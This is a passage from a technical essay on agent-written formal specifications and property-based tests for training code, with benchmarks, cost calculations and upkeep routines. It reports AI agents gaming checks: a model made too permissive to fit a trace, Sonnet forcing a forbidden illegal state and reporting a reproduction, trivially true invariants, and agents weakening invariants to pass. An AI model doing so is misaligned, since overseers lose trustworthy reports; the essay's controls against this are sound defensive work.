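5. The model checker searches for a sequence of steps that breaks an invariant.
6. The agent writes a test that forces the real code through that sequence, usually by inserting pauses. It may not plant an illegal state or change the code's logic.

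If the real code can't follow the sequence, the TLA+ model or the invariant is probably wrong, and the agent goes back to repair it. Without this check against the real code, people would have to sort the real bugs from the false alarms. Of the violations that reached this step, the agent reproduced 47.5% as real bugs and dismissed 48.8% with evidence from the system, so about half were false alarms.

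Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The 160 they had not reported have no outside confirmation, although Specula reproduced every bug that its latest version reported. The median run took 3.69 hours and cost $57, and the most expensive cost $168.

The developers of libgomp, the library that the GCC compiler uses to run programs on several threads, asked for a check of a patch they hadn't yet merged. The patch sped up a barrier, a point where threads wait for each other. Specula found that the new code could lose a cancellation request as the barrier moved to its next round, so some threads would stop while the rest carried on. It also found a deadlock at least five years old in an existing barrier. The run took about six hours, and people still needed another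 hour and a half to confirm the two bugs. The patch was meant to make the code faster without changing its behaviour, and ByteDance's engineers made many changes of that kind during their training runs.

### A repair that fitted the trace

An agent that has to make a TLA+ model match a trace can cheat by making the model too permissive. This happened with Kudu-Raft, an implementation of the published Raft protocol. Raft keeps the same log on several servers by having one server, the leader, send new entries to the others, its followers. The TLA+ model couldn't reproduce one of the traces, so the agent changed it to let a follower replace the end of its log with whatever the leader's message contained. The trace then replayed without an error.

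Suppose a follower has committed entries 1, 2 and 3, then receives a delayed message that the leader sent when only entries 1 and 2 existed. Under the agent's repair, the follower replaces the end of its log with the old message's contents and loses entry 3. The real code removes entries only if they conflict with the message, so it keeps entry 3.

Replaying traces couldn't reveal the mistake, because it only tests whether the TLA+ model allows what the code did. Even a model that allowed everything would pass. Specula also checks each repaired model against the protocol's invariants. The faulty repair violated the invariant that any two servers agree on every entry both have committed, and the agent then wrote the correct rule.

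This combination still leaves gaps. A review on the blog emptysqua.re points out that recorded traces cover a tiny part of what a program can do, and that the model checker explores a different part of what the specification allows. Both checks can pass even if the code does something that is missing from both the traces and the TLA+ model. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that Specula doesn't guarantee that it has modelled everything or found every invariant.

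### How much depends on the language model

Cheng and colleagues compared several arrangements on the same five systems to separate Specula's contribution from the language model's. They used three of Anthropic's Claude models, of which Opus 4.8 is the most capable and Haiku 4.5 the least. They also graded the TLA+ models with the benchmark from *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which scores each TLA+ model on its syntax, whether it runs without errors, how well it agrees with recorded traces, and whether it satisfies invariants that people supply.

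| Arrangement | Benchmark score | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 10 |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 with standard TLA+ tools | 82% | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 81% | 2 |

Both the procedure and the language model matter a great deal. The benchmark score is a poor guide to usefulness, since Sonnet scored 93% but found only a sixth of the bugs. Sonnet also cost more per bug, at about $59 against $16 with Opus.

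Sonnet's results would also have needed more checking. It tried to reproduce 39 false bugs and correctly dismissed 33. For the other six, it put the running system into an illegal state, which the instructions forbade, and reported that it had reproduced the bug. Opus never did this with the same instructions. A team that switches to a weaker language model to save money may have to inspect every reproduction by hand.

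Language models have quickly improved at writing specifications. In the original benchmark, Cheng, Tang and colleagues gave four language models from mid-2025 the Raft code of the database Etcd and asked for a TLA+ specification. Only Claude Sonnet 4 produced one that could be compared with traces, and that specification matched under 8% of the code's actions. The prompt also listed which actions to include and which to leave out. According to the emptysqua.re review, someone who could write such a list would already have done most of the work. By May 2026, according to an article by the Specula team for SIGOPS, leading language models averaged about 46% for agreement with traces and 41% for invariants across the benchmark's 11 systems.

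The SIGOPS article also reports that language models often score low because they reproduce published examples instead of describing the code they are given. When the team asked Claude to specify Etcd's code, it produced something very close to the specification in the appendix of the Raft paper. In ZooKeeper's leader election, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude Sonnet's TLA+ specification kept both, as many textbook examples do. This is a serious weakness for a lab, whose own code may differ from anything published in exactly the places where it needs checking.

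### Specifications written from a description

Agents do worse when an engineer has a description of a new design but no code to compare it with, although the published figures are hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on descriptions taken from the comments in public specifications. With the best prompt style for each measure, 26.6% of attempts by 25 open-weight models had valid syntax and 8.6% passed the model checker. This is weak evidence about current coding agents because many of these models were small or old, none could run the checker and correct its own mistakes, and some failures came from problems such as a missing module.

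Scores could also be too high because a language model may have seen the answers in training. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *ALIAS* by renaming the variables and definitions in 111 tasks. Opus 4.8 was correct on 28% of attempts with the original names and 18% with random ones, which suggests memorisation.

Most of the drop came instead from the grader, which looked up properties by name even though the descriptions often didn't give those names. One task describes a barrier and is graded on a property called `TypeOK`, a conventional name that a language model can guess. After renaming, the grader looked for `Octvcq`, which nobody could guess. When the researchers compared behaviour rather than names, on the 90 tasks where they could, Opus 4.8 scored 38% with the original names and 35% with the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

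Memorising exact specifications therefore explains little of the score. But the renaming kept the names of famous algorithms such as Paxos, so the models may still have written the textbook protocol regardless of what the code does, a problem the SIGOPS article describes. And 38% is too low for anyone to use such a specification without checking it.

The name-based grader also accepted an output that defined `TypeOK` as `TRUE`. Such an invariant holds in every state and can't catch anything, so an agent can always satisfy a model checker by writing one. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by changing each invariant slightly and running the checker again. If a counter can take any value from 0 to N, an invariant with the range changed to 1 to N should fail when the counter is 0. `TRUE` has no range to change, so it never fails. The paper's 20-billion-parameter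 model, trained for this task, wrote specifications that passed both checks for nine of 30 problems.

### Property-based tests for Python libraries

Agents can write property-based tests for Python directly, and there is more evidence about how well this works. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent read 100 Python packages, looked for properties that the code or its documentation claimed, tested them with Hypothesis, and reported the failures it judged to be bugs. It wrote 984 reports at $5.56 each.

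The researchers examined 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting. That works out to about $10 per valid bug and $17 per bug worth reporting. These figures are slightly optimistic because the sample excluded the fifth of the reports that a language model had ranked lowest.

One bug was in NumPy, the numerical library that much machine learning code depends on. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution, which has no negative values, sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding. NumPy's developers merged the fix. In another case, the agent reported that a date library put Easter on days other than Sunday, and the developers replied that this was intended because of a difference between calendars. The researchers often disagreed at first about what counted as a bug, with an initial agreement score of 0.31, where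 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The best evidence for machine learning code comes from Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. They ran the same kind of agent on ten programs, including PyTorch, JAX, and two engines that serve language models, vLLM and SGLang. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of them for bugs that other people had already reported. Of the remaining 136, developers had confirmed 65, including at least one in each program, and rejected three.

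One test covers `jax.lax.pmean`, a close relative of all-reduce that averages a tensor over groups of devices. Each device has to be in exactly one group, and randomly generated lists rarely satisfy that, so the agent wrote a generator that gives every device a label and groups devices with the same label. The test computes the averages separately in NumPy and compares them with JAX's. A vLLM reply has no single correct value, but it shouldn't depend on which other requests the engine is handling, so the agent compared two runs.

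The agent can also write a reference model. To test cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times, it wrote 92 lines of Python that work out when a job should run according to the manual. Comparing the results with cronie's exposed a mismatch for a job set to run every second day of the week, which cronie also listed for the day after.

Agents have become better at finding known faults too. *PBT-Bench* (2026) contains bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. An agent should be able to expose them by reading the documentation. The best agent found 83% of them in May 2026. By November, *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reported 88% with a newer Claude model, Opus 5.

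Naziri and colleagues found that 78% of the agent's tests were based on a property stated in the documentation. This is encouraging for PyTorch, which is thoroughly documented, but less so for a training loop documented only by a few comments.

### What carries over to a training stack

Specula's results come from code that differs from a training stack in several ways. The 48 systems are all distributed or concurrent, and they use C, C#, C++, Erlang, Go, Java and Rust, but not Python. The paper classifies 18 of them as implementations of Raft and another 14 as implementations of other protocols for getting servers to agree, so the agent could draw on a large published literature for two-thirds of the systems.

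The programming language is probably the smallest obstacle, because a TLA+ model doesn't depend on it and Specula would mainly need a way to log events from Python. The lack of literature matters more, though perhaps less than it seems, because only 21% of Specula's invariants came from protocols and the rest were about the particular code.

The type of fault matters most. Specula looks for harmful orders of events. The parts of a training stack prone to these include saving checkpoints in the background, restarting a failed machine, and sending new weights to the program that generates replies in reinforcement learning. Suppose each GPU saves its share of the weights while training continues. A slow GPU might save its values from step 5,001 in the checkpoint for step 5,000. The invariant is that all pieces of a finished checkpoint come from the same step. A TLA+ model with two GPUs and a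 few steps could expose the fault, and an agent could reproduce it on two real GPUs by adding a pause.

Cheng and colleagues haven't tried Specula on code like this, so its hit rate there is unknown. It also wouldn't help with the numerical parts of training. A gradient that is eight times too large is wrong whatever order events happen in, and TLA+ models usually leave out such calculations. Property-based tests suit those parts better, and the bugs Naziri and colleagues found in PyTorch and JAX show that agents can write useful ones.

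### The payback calculation with cheaper writing

With ShardStore's cost of 21 person-months, savings of 2 person-months a month and upkeep of 0.5, a specification had to stay valid for 14 months to break even. Suppose that an agent reduces C, the cost of writing, to 0.5 person-months and M, the monthly upkeep, to 0.3, while B, the monthly savings, is still 2. The break-even life is then

```
0.5 / (2 − 0.3) = 0.29 months, or about 9 days
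```

The new values of C and M are assumptions. The agent's cost hardly affects them, because $57 pays for about 14 minutes of an engineer's time at $40,000 per person-month. A C of 0.5 leaves about two weeks for people to set up the component to run by itself, read the invariants and confirm the first bugs.

Keeping B at 2 is a bigger assumption, because it means the agent's specification prevents as much loss as an expert's would. With Haiku 4.5, which found no bugs, B would have been close to zero.

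| C | B | M | Break-even life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 0.5 | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 9 days |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 18 days |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 15 days |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Never repays |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Never repays |

Doubling the cost of writing now adds only nine days. Rearranging the condition for breaking even shows why:

```
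B > M + C × λ
```

Here λ is the monthly chance that the specification becomes obsolete. If the specification is expected to last 14 months, C × λ is 1.5 person-months per month when C is 21, but only 0.04 when C is 0.5. At the lower value of C, the condition is almost the same as B > M. A specification that lasts six weeks can then be worth writing if it saves more work each month than it creates.

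People do most of that work. Running Specula again after each of the 31 updates that ByteDance made in one month would cost about $1,800 at the median price, equivalent to 0.04 person-months of work. Checking alarms can take much more work. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, the agent wrote tests for 300 features of the ten programs. The language model bill for all the tests was $671, equivalent to less than 0.02 person-months. The tests produced 627 distinct failures, and the researchers examined 30 and judged nine to be real faults. If that 30% holds for the rest, about 440 were false alarms. Dismissing them would take 0.7 person-months at 15 minutes each, or 11 at half a day each.

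A team can apply the same condition to a single alarm. If a share p of alarms are real, each real one saves v days of work and each alarm takes t days to check, then checking them pays only if

```
p × v > t
```

If 30% of alarms are real and each alarm takes half a day to check, catching a real bug has to save at least 1.7 days to justify the checking. If 10% are real, it has to save five. Many bugs in research code take less than an hour to fix once someone notices them, so catching them this way is worthwhile only if they would otherwise have ruined an expensive run. Specula's reproduction step removes nearly all the false alarms before a person sees them, and it gives the engineer a failing test that makes each real bug quicker to confirm.

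Being able to generate specifications cheaply also tempts a lab to write them for everything. A hundred specifications with an M of 0.3 each would need 30 people working full time, regardless of what the agent charged. For a single two-week experiment on 64 GPUs, B was 0.008 person-months a month, so the experiment could justify a specification only if it needed less than about 75 minutes of human attention a month, even if the agent wrote it for free.

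### When the code's mistakes end up in the specification

A specification should describe what the code is meant to do, so an agent that writes one by reading what the code actually does may record a mistake as a requirement. This is a serious worry for Specula, because 87% of its invariants cite code or comments as evidence.

Shukla and colleagues describe an example from a chat application. Its requirements said that a member with the right permission could remove anyone who didn't outrank them, including members of equal rank. The program checked this rule in two places. The server's check was correct, but the code that decided whether to show the "remove" button did not allow equal ranks. Two agents found the disagreement, one that had read only the program and one that had read the requirements first. The agent that had read only the program suggested changing the server to match the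 button, which would have made the tests pass but broken the server's correct check.

In research code, the equivalent is a length penalty with a plus sign where the researcher meant a minus. The code is consistent, so an agent that reads only the code could easily conclude that longer replies should score higher.

Inferred specifications are still useful, because programmers rarely make the same mistake everywhere. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, one module notified every dependent component when it set up a group but none of them when it removed the group. Specula's invariant was that removal must notify every component that set-up had notified. The agent could infer this from the set-up code, which was correct, and use it to find the fault in the removal code. Code is also seldom the only evidence for an invariant. About 74% of the invariants cite issue reports, pull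 requests or security advisories, and 20% cite documentation or published literature.

Existing code is sometimes the right source for a specification. When engineers rewrite a module only for speed, the new version should behave as the old one did, and a specification inferred from the old code describes that behavior. It may preserve mistakes, but those were already in the old code.

For new behaviour, the agent needs a statement of intent from outside the code. Shukla and colleagues had their agent write its first invariants from the requirements, before it was allowed to open the program. It could then use the code to add or revise invariants and to look for inputs that might break them, but not to decide what the right behaviour was. They compared this agent with one that saw only the code, on 25 applications that coding agents had built. A language model acting as reviewer counted 169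 distinct bugs:

| Found by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Both agents | 70 |
| Only the agent that read the requirements first | 56 |
| Only the agent that read just the code | 43 |

The researchers checked 25 of these by hand and agreed that all were bugs. Malformed or out-of-range input was involved in 49% of the bugs that only the code-reading agent found, but in only 16% of those that only the other agent found. Of the latter, 61% were wrong calculations or faults in how the application's state changed. Machine learning researchers mostly control what goes into their own training code, so they probably have more to gain from the other agent's tests, which start with intent.

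The requirements in these applications were detailed, and Shukla and colleagues expect worse results from a thin or outdated document. A researcher with a new idea usually has no requirements document. For the length penalty, though, three sentences would be enough, one for each property the penalty should have. If the researcher writes them before the agent opens the code, the agent can turn each one into a test.

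### Specifications that outlive the code

If an agent can replace a module in an afternoon, the code is no longer worth much, and its specification may become the part to keep. Ryan Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which had agents write a million-line product, already works partly this way. Latent Space reports that the team released Symphony, its tool for coordinating coding agents, as a "ghost library", a detailed specification with one example implementation that other people's agents can use to build their own version. Lopopolo says the only scarce resource is "the synchronous human attention of my team".

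Frequent rewriting also raises B, because each rewrite is another chance to introduce a mistake that the specification can catch. A check on a module that agents rewrite monthly tests twelve times as many rewrites as a check on a module that people rewrite yearly.

However, this helps only where the intended behaviour stays the same, and agents may make it change more often by letting researchers try more ideas. A description that lasts may also be too vague to check. Two agents can build different programs from the same text wherever it leaves details unspecified. Shukla and colleagues cite an analysis of applications built by agents, in which a substantial share of the failures came from requirements the agent had left out or misunderstood.

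An agent that infers a specification entirely from the code may accept the code's mistakes. This is a risk for a team that generates a new specification after each rewrite, which it could afford to do at $57 each. Suppose a rewrite of the checkpoint code stops waiting for the slowest GPU. A specification inferred from that version might omit the requirement that all the pieces come from the same step, and then the rewrite would pass.

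The TLA+ model describes how the code works, so the agent should regenerate it after each rewrite. The team should keep the invariants and check the new model against them. Some invariants will still become obsolete, such as one about libgomp's cancellation flag once someone designs a barrier without that flag. But the invariant about checkpoints would apply to any design, and a person can read a page of such invariants much faster than a rewrite of several thousand lines. This works only if the agent rewriting the code can't relax the invariants without someone's approval.

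## Keeping specifications in step with changing code

When people and agents keep rewriting the code under a specification, some checks will eventually fail, and the team needs a routine for dealing with the failures:

1. Run the conformance checks on every change to the code.
2. Name an owner for each specification, who has to respond when a check fails.
3. Decide whether the code is wrong, the specification is out of date or the check itself is faulty.
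4. Record the decision with the change.
5. Delete any specification that nobody will maintain.

Amazon, Microsoft and MongoDB have each tried to keep specifications and a changing codebase in agreement, with very different results.

### What upkeep has cost

Amazon's s2n is an open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Engineers proved that parts of its C code match their specifications, and from November 2016 the project reran the proofs on every proposed change. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill report in *Formal Methods at Scale* that such proofs need careful design at the start but can often be rerun automatically after the code changes. In roughly the first year, the s2n proofs ran 956 times and engineers had to update them by hand three times. Many of those runs followed changes to other parts of the library, so the ratio somewhat overstates how well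 the proofs tolerate changes to the code they cover. Still, three updates a year is very little upkeep for proofs that took 14 months of work to set up.

One of the proofs covers HMAC, a calculation that lets the receiver of a message detect tampering. The definition of HMAC has hardly changed since 2002, and the proof mostly concerns what each function receives and returns, so engineers could usually rewrite the inside of a function without breaking the proof. But the proof also relied on the exact layout of some data structures from another library. A later change replaced those structures and broke the proof, according to lrstewart in the issue *EVP hashing broken the HMAC SAW proof*. lrstewart suggests either updating the proof or giving up s2n's own HMAC code, in which case the project could delete the proof too.

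Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs a tamper-proof ledger service, changes at a pace closer to that of research code. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports that its developers were merging an average of 16 pull requests a week at the time. CCF's servers agree on a shared log through a heavily modified version of Raft. The team wrote a TLA+ model of this protocol, added 15 logging statements to the code, and now replays traces from its tests against the model as part of its automatic checks.

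Getting most of the traces to match the model took about two engineer-months, including improvements to the TLA+ model checker. The team made 107 changes to the model and 88 to the file that connects it to the traces. A second specification, of what CCF's clients can observe, took only one engineer-week. CCF's developers wrote it with little help from the formal methods expert, so they could also own the result. Over the whole effort, the team found six serious bugs before they affected a customer.

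Checking every state of the CCF model on each change would be far too slow, since an exhaustive check takes from minutes to days on a 128-core machine, according to Microsoft's *TLA+ Specifications*. For routine changes, the team instead explores random paths through the model for a fixed time, which Decentralized Thoughts' *Reasoning about Distributed Protocols with Smart Casual Verification* (2025) calls "surprisingly effective". But a 48-hour exhaustive run found the first bug, so it makes sense to run one after any change to the protocol.

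Neither s2n nor CCF has published hours of upkeep per month, which a team would need for the break-even calculation.

### Why MongoDB abandoned one method

Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, tried to check traces from MongoDB's server against a TLA+ model, as Microsoft later did for CCF. They started with an existing model of how servers learn which writes are committed, and hoped to check traces from all 423 handwritten replication tests. After 10 weeks of engineering work, they had tried five of those tests and one randomised test. Only one handwritten test had passed, and they cancelled the project.

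Recording the server's state was the hardest part. Each log entry had to capture several variables at the same moment. Because the server ran many threads, this meant taking locks in an order that could freeze it. Working around this took about a month.

The model was also deliberately simpler than the server. For example, it allowed only one leader at a time, but the real system can briefly have two. The engineers added or changed 252 of the model's 345 lines to bring it closer to the code, and checking time rose from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. They stopped because they expected the next specification to take nearly as much work as this one. A model of the server's locks, for instance, would have needed different variables and logging.

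CCF's team also had a large C++ program that was older than its specification. But CCF's consensus code was only about 2,200 lines long, while MongoDB's replication code ran to tens of thousands. CCF also had a test driver that ran the servers one step at a time under a single clock. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis (2025) still considers the method worthwhile, but would now resolve any mismatch immediately and log events that are easy to observe, such as network messages. In a training framework, that would mean logging calls to collective operations instead of trying to capture every process's internal state.

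The same 2020 paper describes a success with Realm Sync, a separate MongoDB product that merged edits made on different devices. In four weeks, one engineer wrote a TLA+ model of the rules for merging edits to a list and a program that turned every path through the model into a test. The 4,913 tests reached all 86 branches of the merging code. Handwritten tests had reached 18, and a tool that tried about 8 million random inputs had reached 79. The code was a self-contained function of about 1,000 lines with defined inputs and outputs, so a test could control everything it did.

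MongoDB has since returned to this method for its storage engine, which also has a clean interface. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) reports that a model with two keys and two transactions produces 87,143 tests, which take about 40 minutes to generate and run.

### Wrong code or an outdated specification

A failed check shows only that the code and the specification disagree. CCF's team found a good way to tell which is wrong. The leader in CCF tracks how much of its log each follower has. In the TLA+ model, this number stayed the same when a follower rejected a message, but a trace showed that the real code could lower it. The engineers changed one line of the model to match the code and left the invariants alone. The checker then found a 34-state sequence that broke a main invariant, so the code was wrong. A new test of the real program confirmed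 that the leader could treat entries as committed too early.

If the invariants had still held, the code's behaviour would probably have been acceptable and the model out of date. This method needs invariants that are separate from the model. With only a reference model such as the hash map, someone has to check the documentation or ask whoever relies on the code to decide whether the code or the model should change.

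A bad fix can also pass model checking when the model is outdated. CCF's leader nodes skipped a check that Raft requires before counting an entry as committed. The first fix passed every test, and the team merged it. Months later, when the team made the model more accurate, the checker showed that the fix could break the log's guarantees.

Davis and colleagues list two other ways to make a failure go away: avoid the behaviour in tests, or edit the trace so that it looks correct. They used both to save time, but worried that the editing could hide real bugs. Leaving a known mismatch in place can also prevent the rest of a trace from being checked. When MongoDB's server worked out whether a majority of members had a write, it wrongly counted new members that were still copying data. The engineers already knew about this bug, which caused a violation after four steps of one trace and left the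 remaining 2,683 steps unchecked. They then changed the test so that all members finished copying before any writes began, and the check could get further.

The record of each decision can be very short:

```
Check:     all pieces of a checkpoint come from one step
Failure:   pieces from steps 5,000 and 5,001
Decision:  code was wrong; saving now waits for every GPU
Decided by: storage team, 3 March
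```

If the team decides to exclude some behaviour for now, the record should also give a date for looking at it again.

### Checking logs from production

Tests cover only the situations that someone arranged, so AWS also checks the logs of running services. P's documentation explains how PObserve does this:

1. A parser, which the service's team writes, turns log lines into events with times.
2. PObserve merges the events from all machines and sorts them by time.
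3. It passes each event to the P specifications that concern it.
4. It reports any event that breaks a specification, and saves the events before it for debugging.

The documentation's example is a server that hands out locks, each of which only one client can hold at a time. In the faulty log, a client asks for a lock that another client already holds, and the server grants it. A lab could use the same method to check that its scheduler never runs two copies of a training job.

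Checking a service's logs with PObserve needs no new logging if the service already records the events the rule covers, but the recorded times must be accurate. Suppose the rule is that only one copy of a job may run at a time. Machine A stops the job at 12:00:05 and machine B starts it at 12:00:06, but B's clock is three seconds slow. B's log gives the start as 12:00:03, so the two copies seem to overlap and the check raises a false alarm. If B's clock were fast, the check could miss a real overlap. PObserve checks the logs after the event, so it can't stop the second copy from starting.

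### Checks that pass without testing anything

Suppose a team checks the invariant about checkpoints like this:

```python
for c in checkpoints:
    if c.status == "finished":
        assert len({piece.step for piece in c.pieces}) == 1
```

Then someone rewrites the storage code and renames the status from `"finished"` to `"complete"`. No checkpoint has the status `"finished"` any more, so the assertion never runs and the check passes whatever the checkpoints contain.

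Any of these methods would expose the problem:

- **Inject a known fault.** Change one piece in a copy of a checkpoint from step 5,000 to step 5,001. The check should fail, but it passes.
- **Measure what the check reaches.** Count how often the assertion runs. The count should equal the number of completed checkpoints, but it is zero.
- **Mutate the specification.** Change `== 1` to `== 2`. Every correct checkpoint should now fail, but the check still passes.

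Counting adds almost no overhead, so the team can do it on every run and treat a count of zero as a failure. The other two methods can run weekly and after any edit to the check. PObserve prints these counts, and in P's example of a correct log, it read 10,000 events and verified all of them. If a new log format made the parser skip most lines, a drop in these counts would be the only warning. The s2n project injects faults by keeping deliberately broken versions of its code and confirming that the proofs fail on them.

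A check can also pass without covering all the relevant code. In *Remove hard-coded assumptions about use_tickets and client_session_resumed in SAW proofs*, RyanGlScott (2021) points out that some of s2n's proofs assumed two features were switched off, so they skipped the code for resuming an earlier session. A list of the lines or branches that the check never reached would reveal gaps like this one and the one caused by ShardStore's oversized test cache.

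A test can also run faulty code without detecting the fault. CCF's existing tests had already triggered a bug that could remove committed entries from a log, but their assertions were too weak to catch it. The team found the bug when it replayed the same tests against the TLA+ model, because the replay checks every step.

Mutating an invariant is a less reliable test when the invariant is too weak. Realm Sync's invariant was that everyone ends up with the same list once they have merged all the edits. Davis and colleagues note that a merge rule that always erased the list would satisfy it, since everyone would end up with the same empty list. Mutating "the same" to "different" would make the check fail, which would wrongly suggest that the original check was sound. Injecting the erasing rule as a fault would reveal the weakness, because the check would still pass. The team could then add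 a requirement that elements nobody edited stay in the list. Similarly, in a training stack, a check that all GPUs hold identical weights would pass if a bug set every weight to zero.

### When the same agent edits the code and the specification

Suppose an agent trying to speed up checkpoint saving removes the wait for the slowest GPU. The invariant check then fails because one checkpoint has pieces from steps 5,000 and 5,001. The agent can make the check pass by putting the wait back, or by editing the invariant to allow a difference of one step and adding a plausible comment. Cheng and colleagues warn that agents do weaken invariants to reach goals like this, and that it is often hard to notice.

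The agent could also narrow the test generator, loosen a tolerance, delete a logging statement or add an assumption like the ones in s2n's proofs, all without changing the invariant. Any protection therefore has to cover every file that affects whether the check passes.

| Control | How it works | What it can miss | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approval | The agent can propose an edit to the specification, but a person has to accept it | A weak edit with a convincing explanation | Changes that edit the specification wait for a person, perhaps half a day |
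| Frozen rule versions | Rules change only at set times, as in Plumbline | Weaknesses already in the frozen version | With monthly versions, a deliberate change waits two weeks on average |
| Independent references | Correct answers come from a program or document that the agent can't edit | Mistakes that the code and the reference share | No delay for rewrites, but people must make each deliberate change twice |

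Separate approval is the best default because most changes shouldn't touch the specification. If one in 20 of CCF's pull requests changed it, the team would have less than one approval a week. A lab with eight times as many pull requests would have about six a week, which would take a reviewer an hour and a half at 15 minutes each. If half of all changes need an edit to the specification, it probably describes how the code works in too much detail, and the owner should simplify it.

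A program can make specification edits easier to approve by checking the new code against the old specification. If the code passes, the edit wasn't necessary for this change and can wait for a separate review. If it fails, the reviewer should see an example that the old rule rejects and the new one accepts, such as the checkpoint with pieces from two steps. Most engineers would spot the problem faster in that example than in a rewritten formula. The comparison also reduces the need to rely on another language model's opinion. Cheng and colleagues consider it untenable to have language models review and repair specifications without well-defined boundaries, though they don't think human review is reliable either.

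Frozen versions of a specification suit rules that apply to every experiment, such as the rule that a resumed run starts from its saved state. They would be a nuisance when specifying a new training objective, since a two-week experiment could end before the next version came out.

An independent reference is worth the extra work for calculations in expensive runs, but it can't be a translation of the code it checks. Realm Sync's engineer wrote the TLA+ model by copying the C++ code and adjusting the syntax, and copied an infinite loop in the process. Comparing the model with the code would never have revealed that bug. The engineer found it only because it crashed the model checker.

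### Short projects and moving staff

Research teams can't always name a specification owner who will still be there in a year, so specifications for shared code should belong to a team rather than one person. Checks for a single experiment can stay in its folder and expire on its planned end date unless someone renews them. When the experiment's code joins the shared codebase, its checks should move with it and get a permanent owner.

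A researcher with a deadline also needs a quick way past a failed check. The team could let anyone suspend a check on their own experiment for a week, as long as they record the reason. At MongoDB, one known problem left everything after it unchecked, so a suspension should cover only the behaviour that failed. Suspensions shouldn't apply to rules about access to data or model weights.

If the owners don't have time to maintain every specification, the team should delete the least valuable ones. Switching off a check but leaving it in the repository is worse, because people may assume it still runs. Version control keeps the deleted file in case anyone wants it back.

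When a specification passes to a new owner, the old owner can inject a known fault and ask the new owner to find it from the failed check. This probably takes about an hour. If the new owner can't explain the failure, the specification is too complicated or needs better documentation.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Before accepting that specifications cover a layer, a reviewer should ask for:

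- the properties in plain language, with the current owner's name and a list of what the checks assume or leave out
- a record showing that the checks ran on the version now in use
- counts of the cases or events they examined, and a list of the code they never reached
- the faults that the team injected, including at least one real bug from the past, and which of them the checks caught
- the most recent failures, and whether the team changed the code, the specification or the check each time
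- every edit that made a rule weaker, with an example of what it newly allows and the name of the person who approved it
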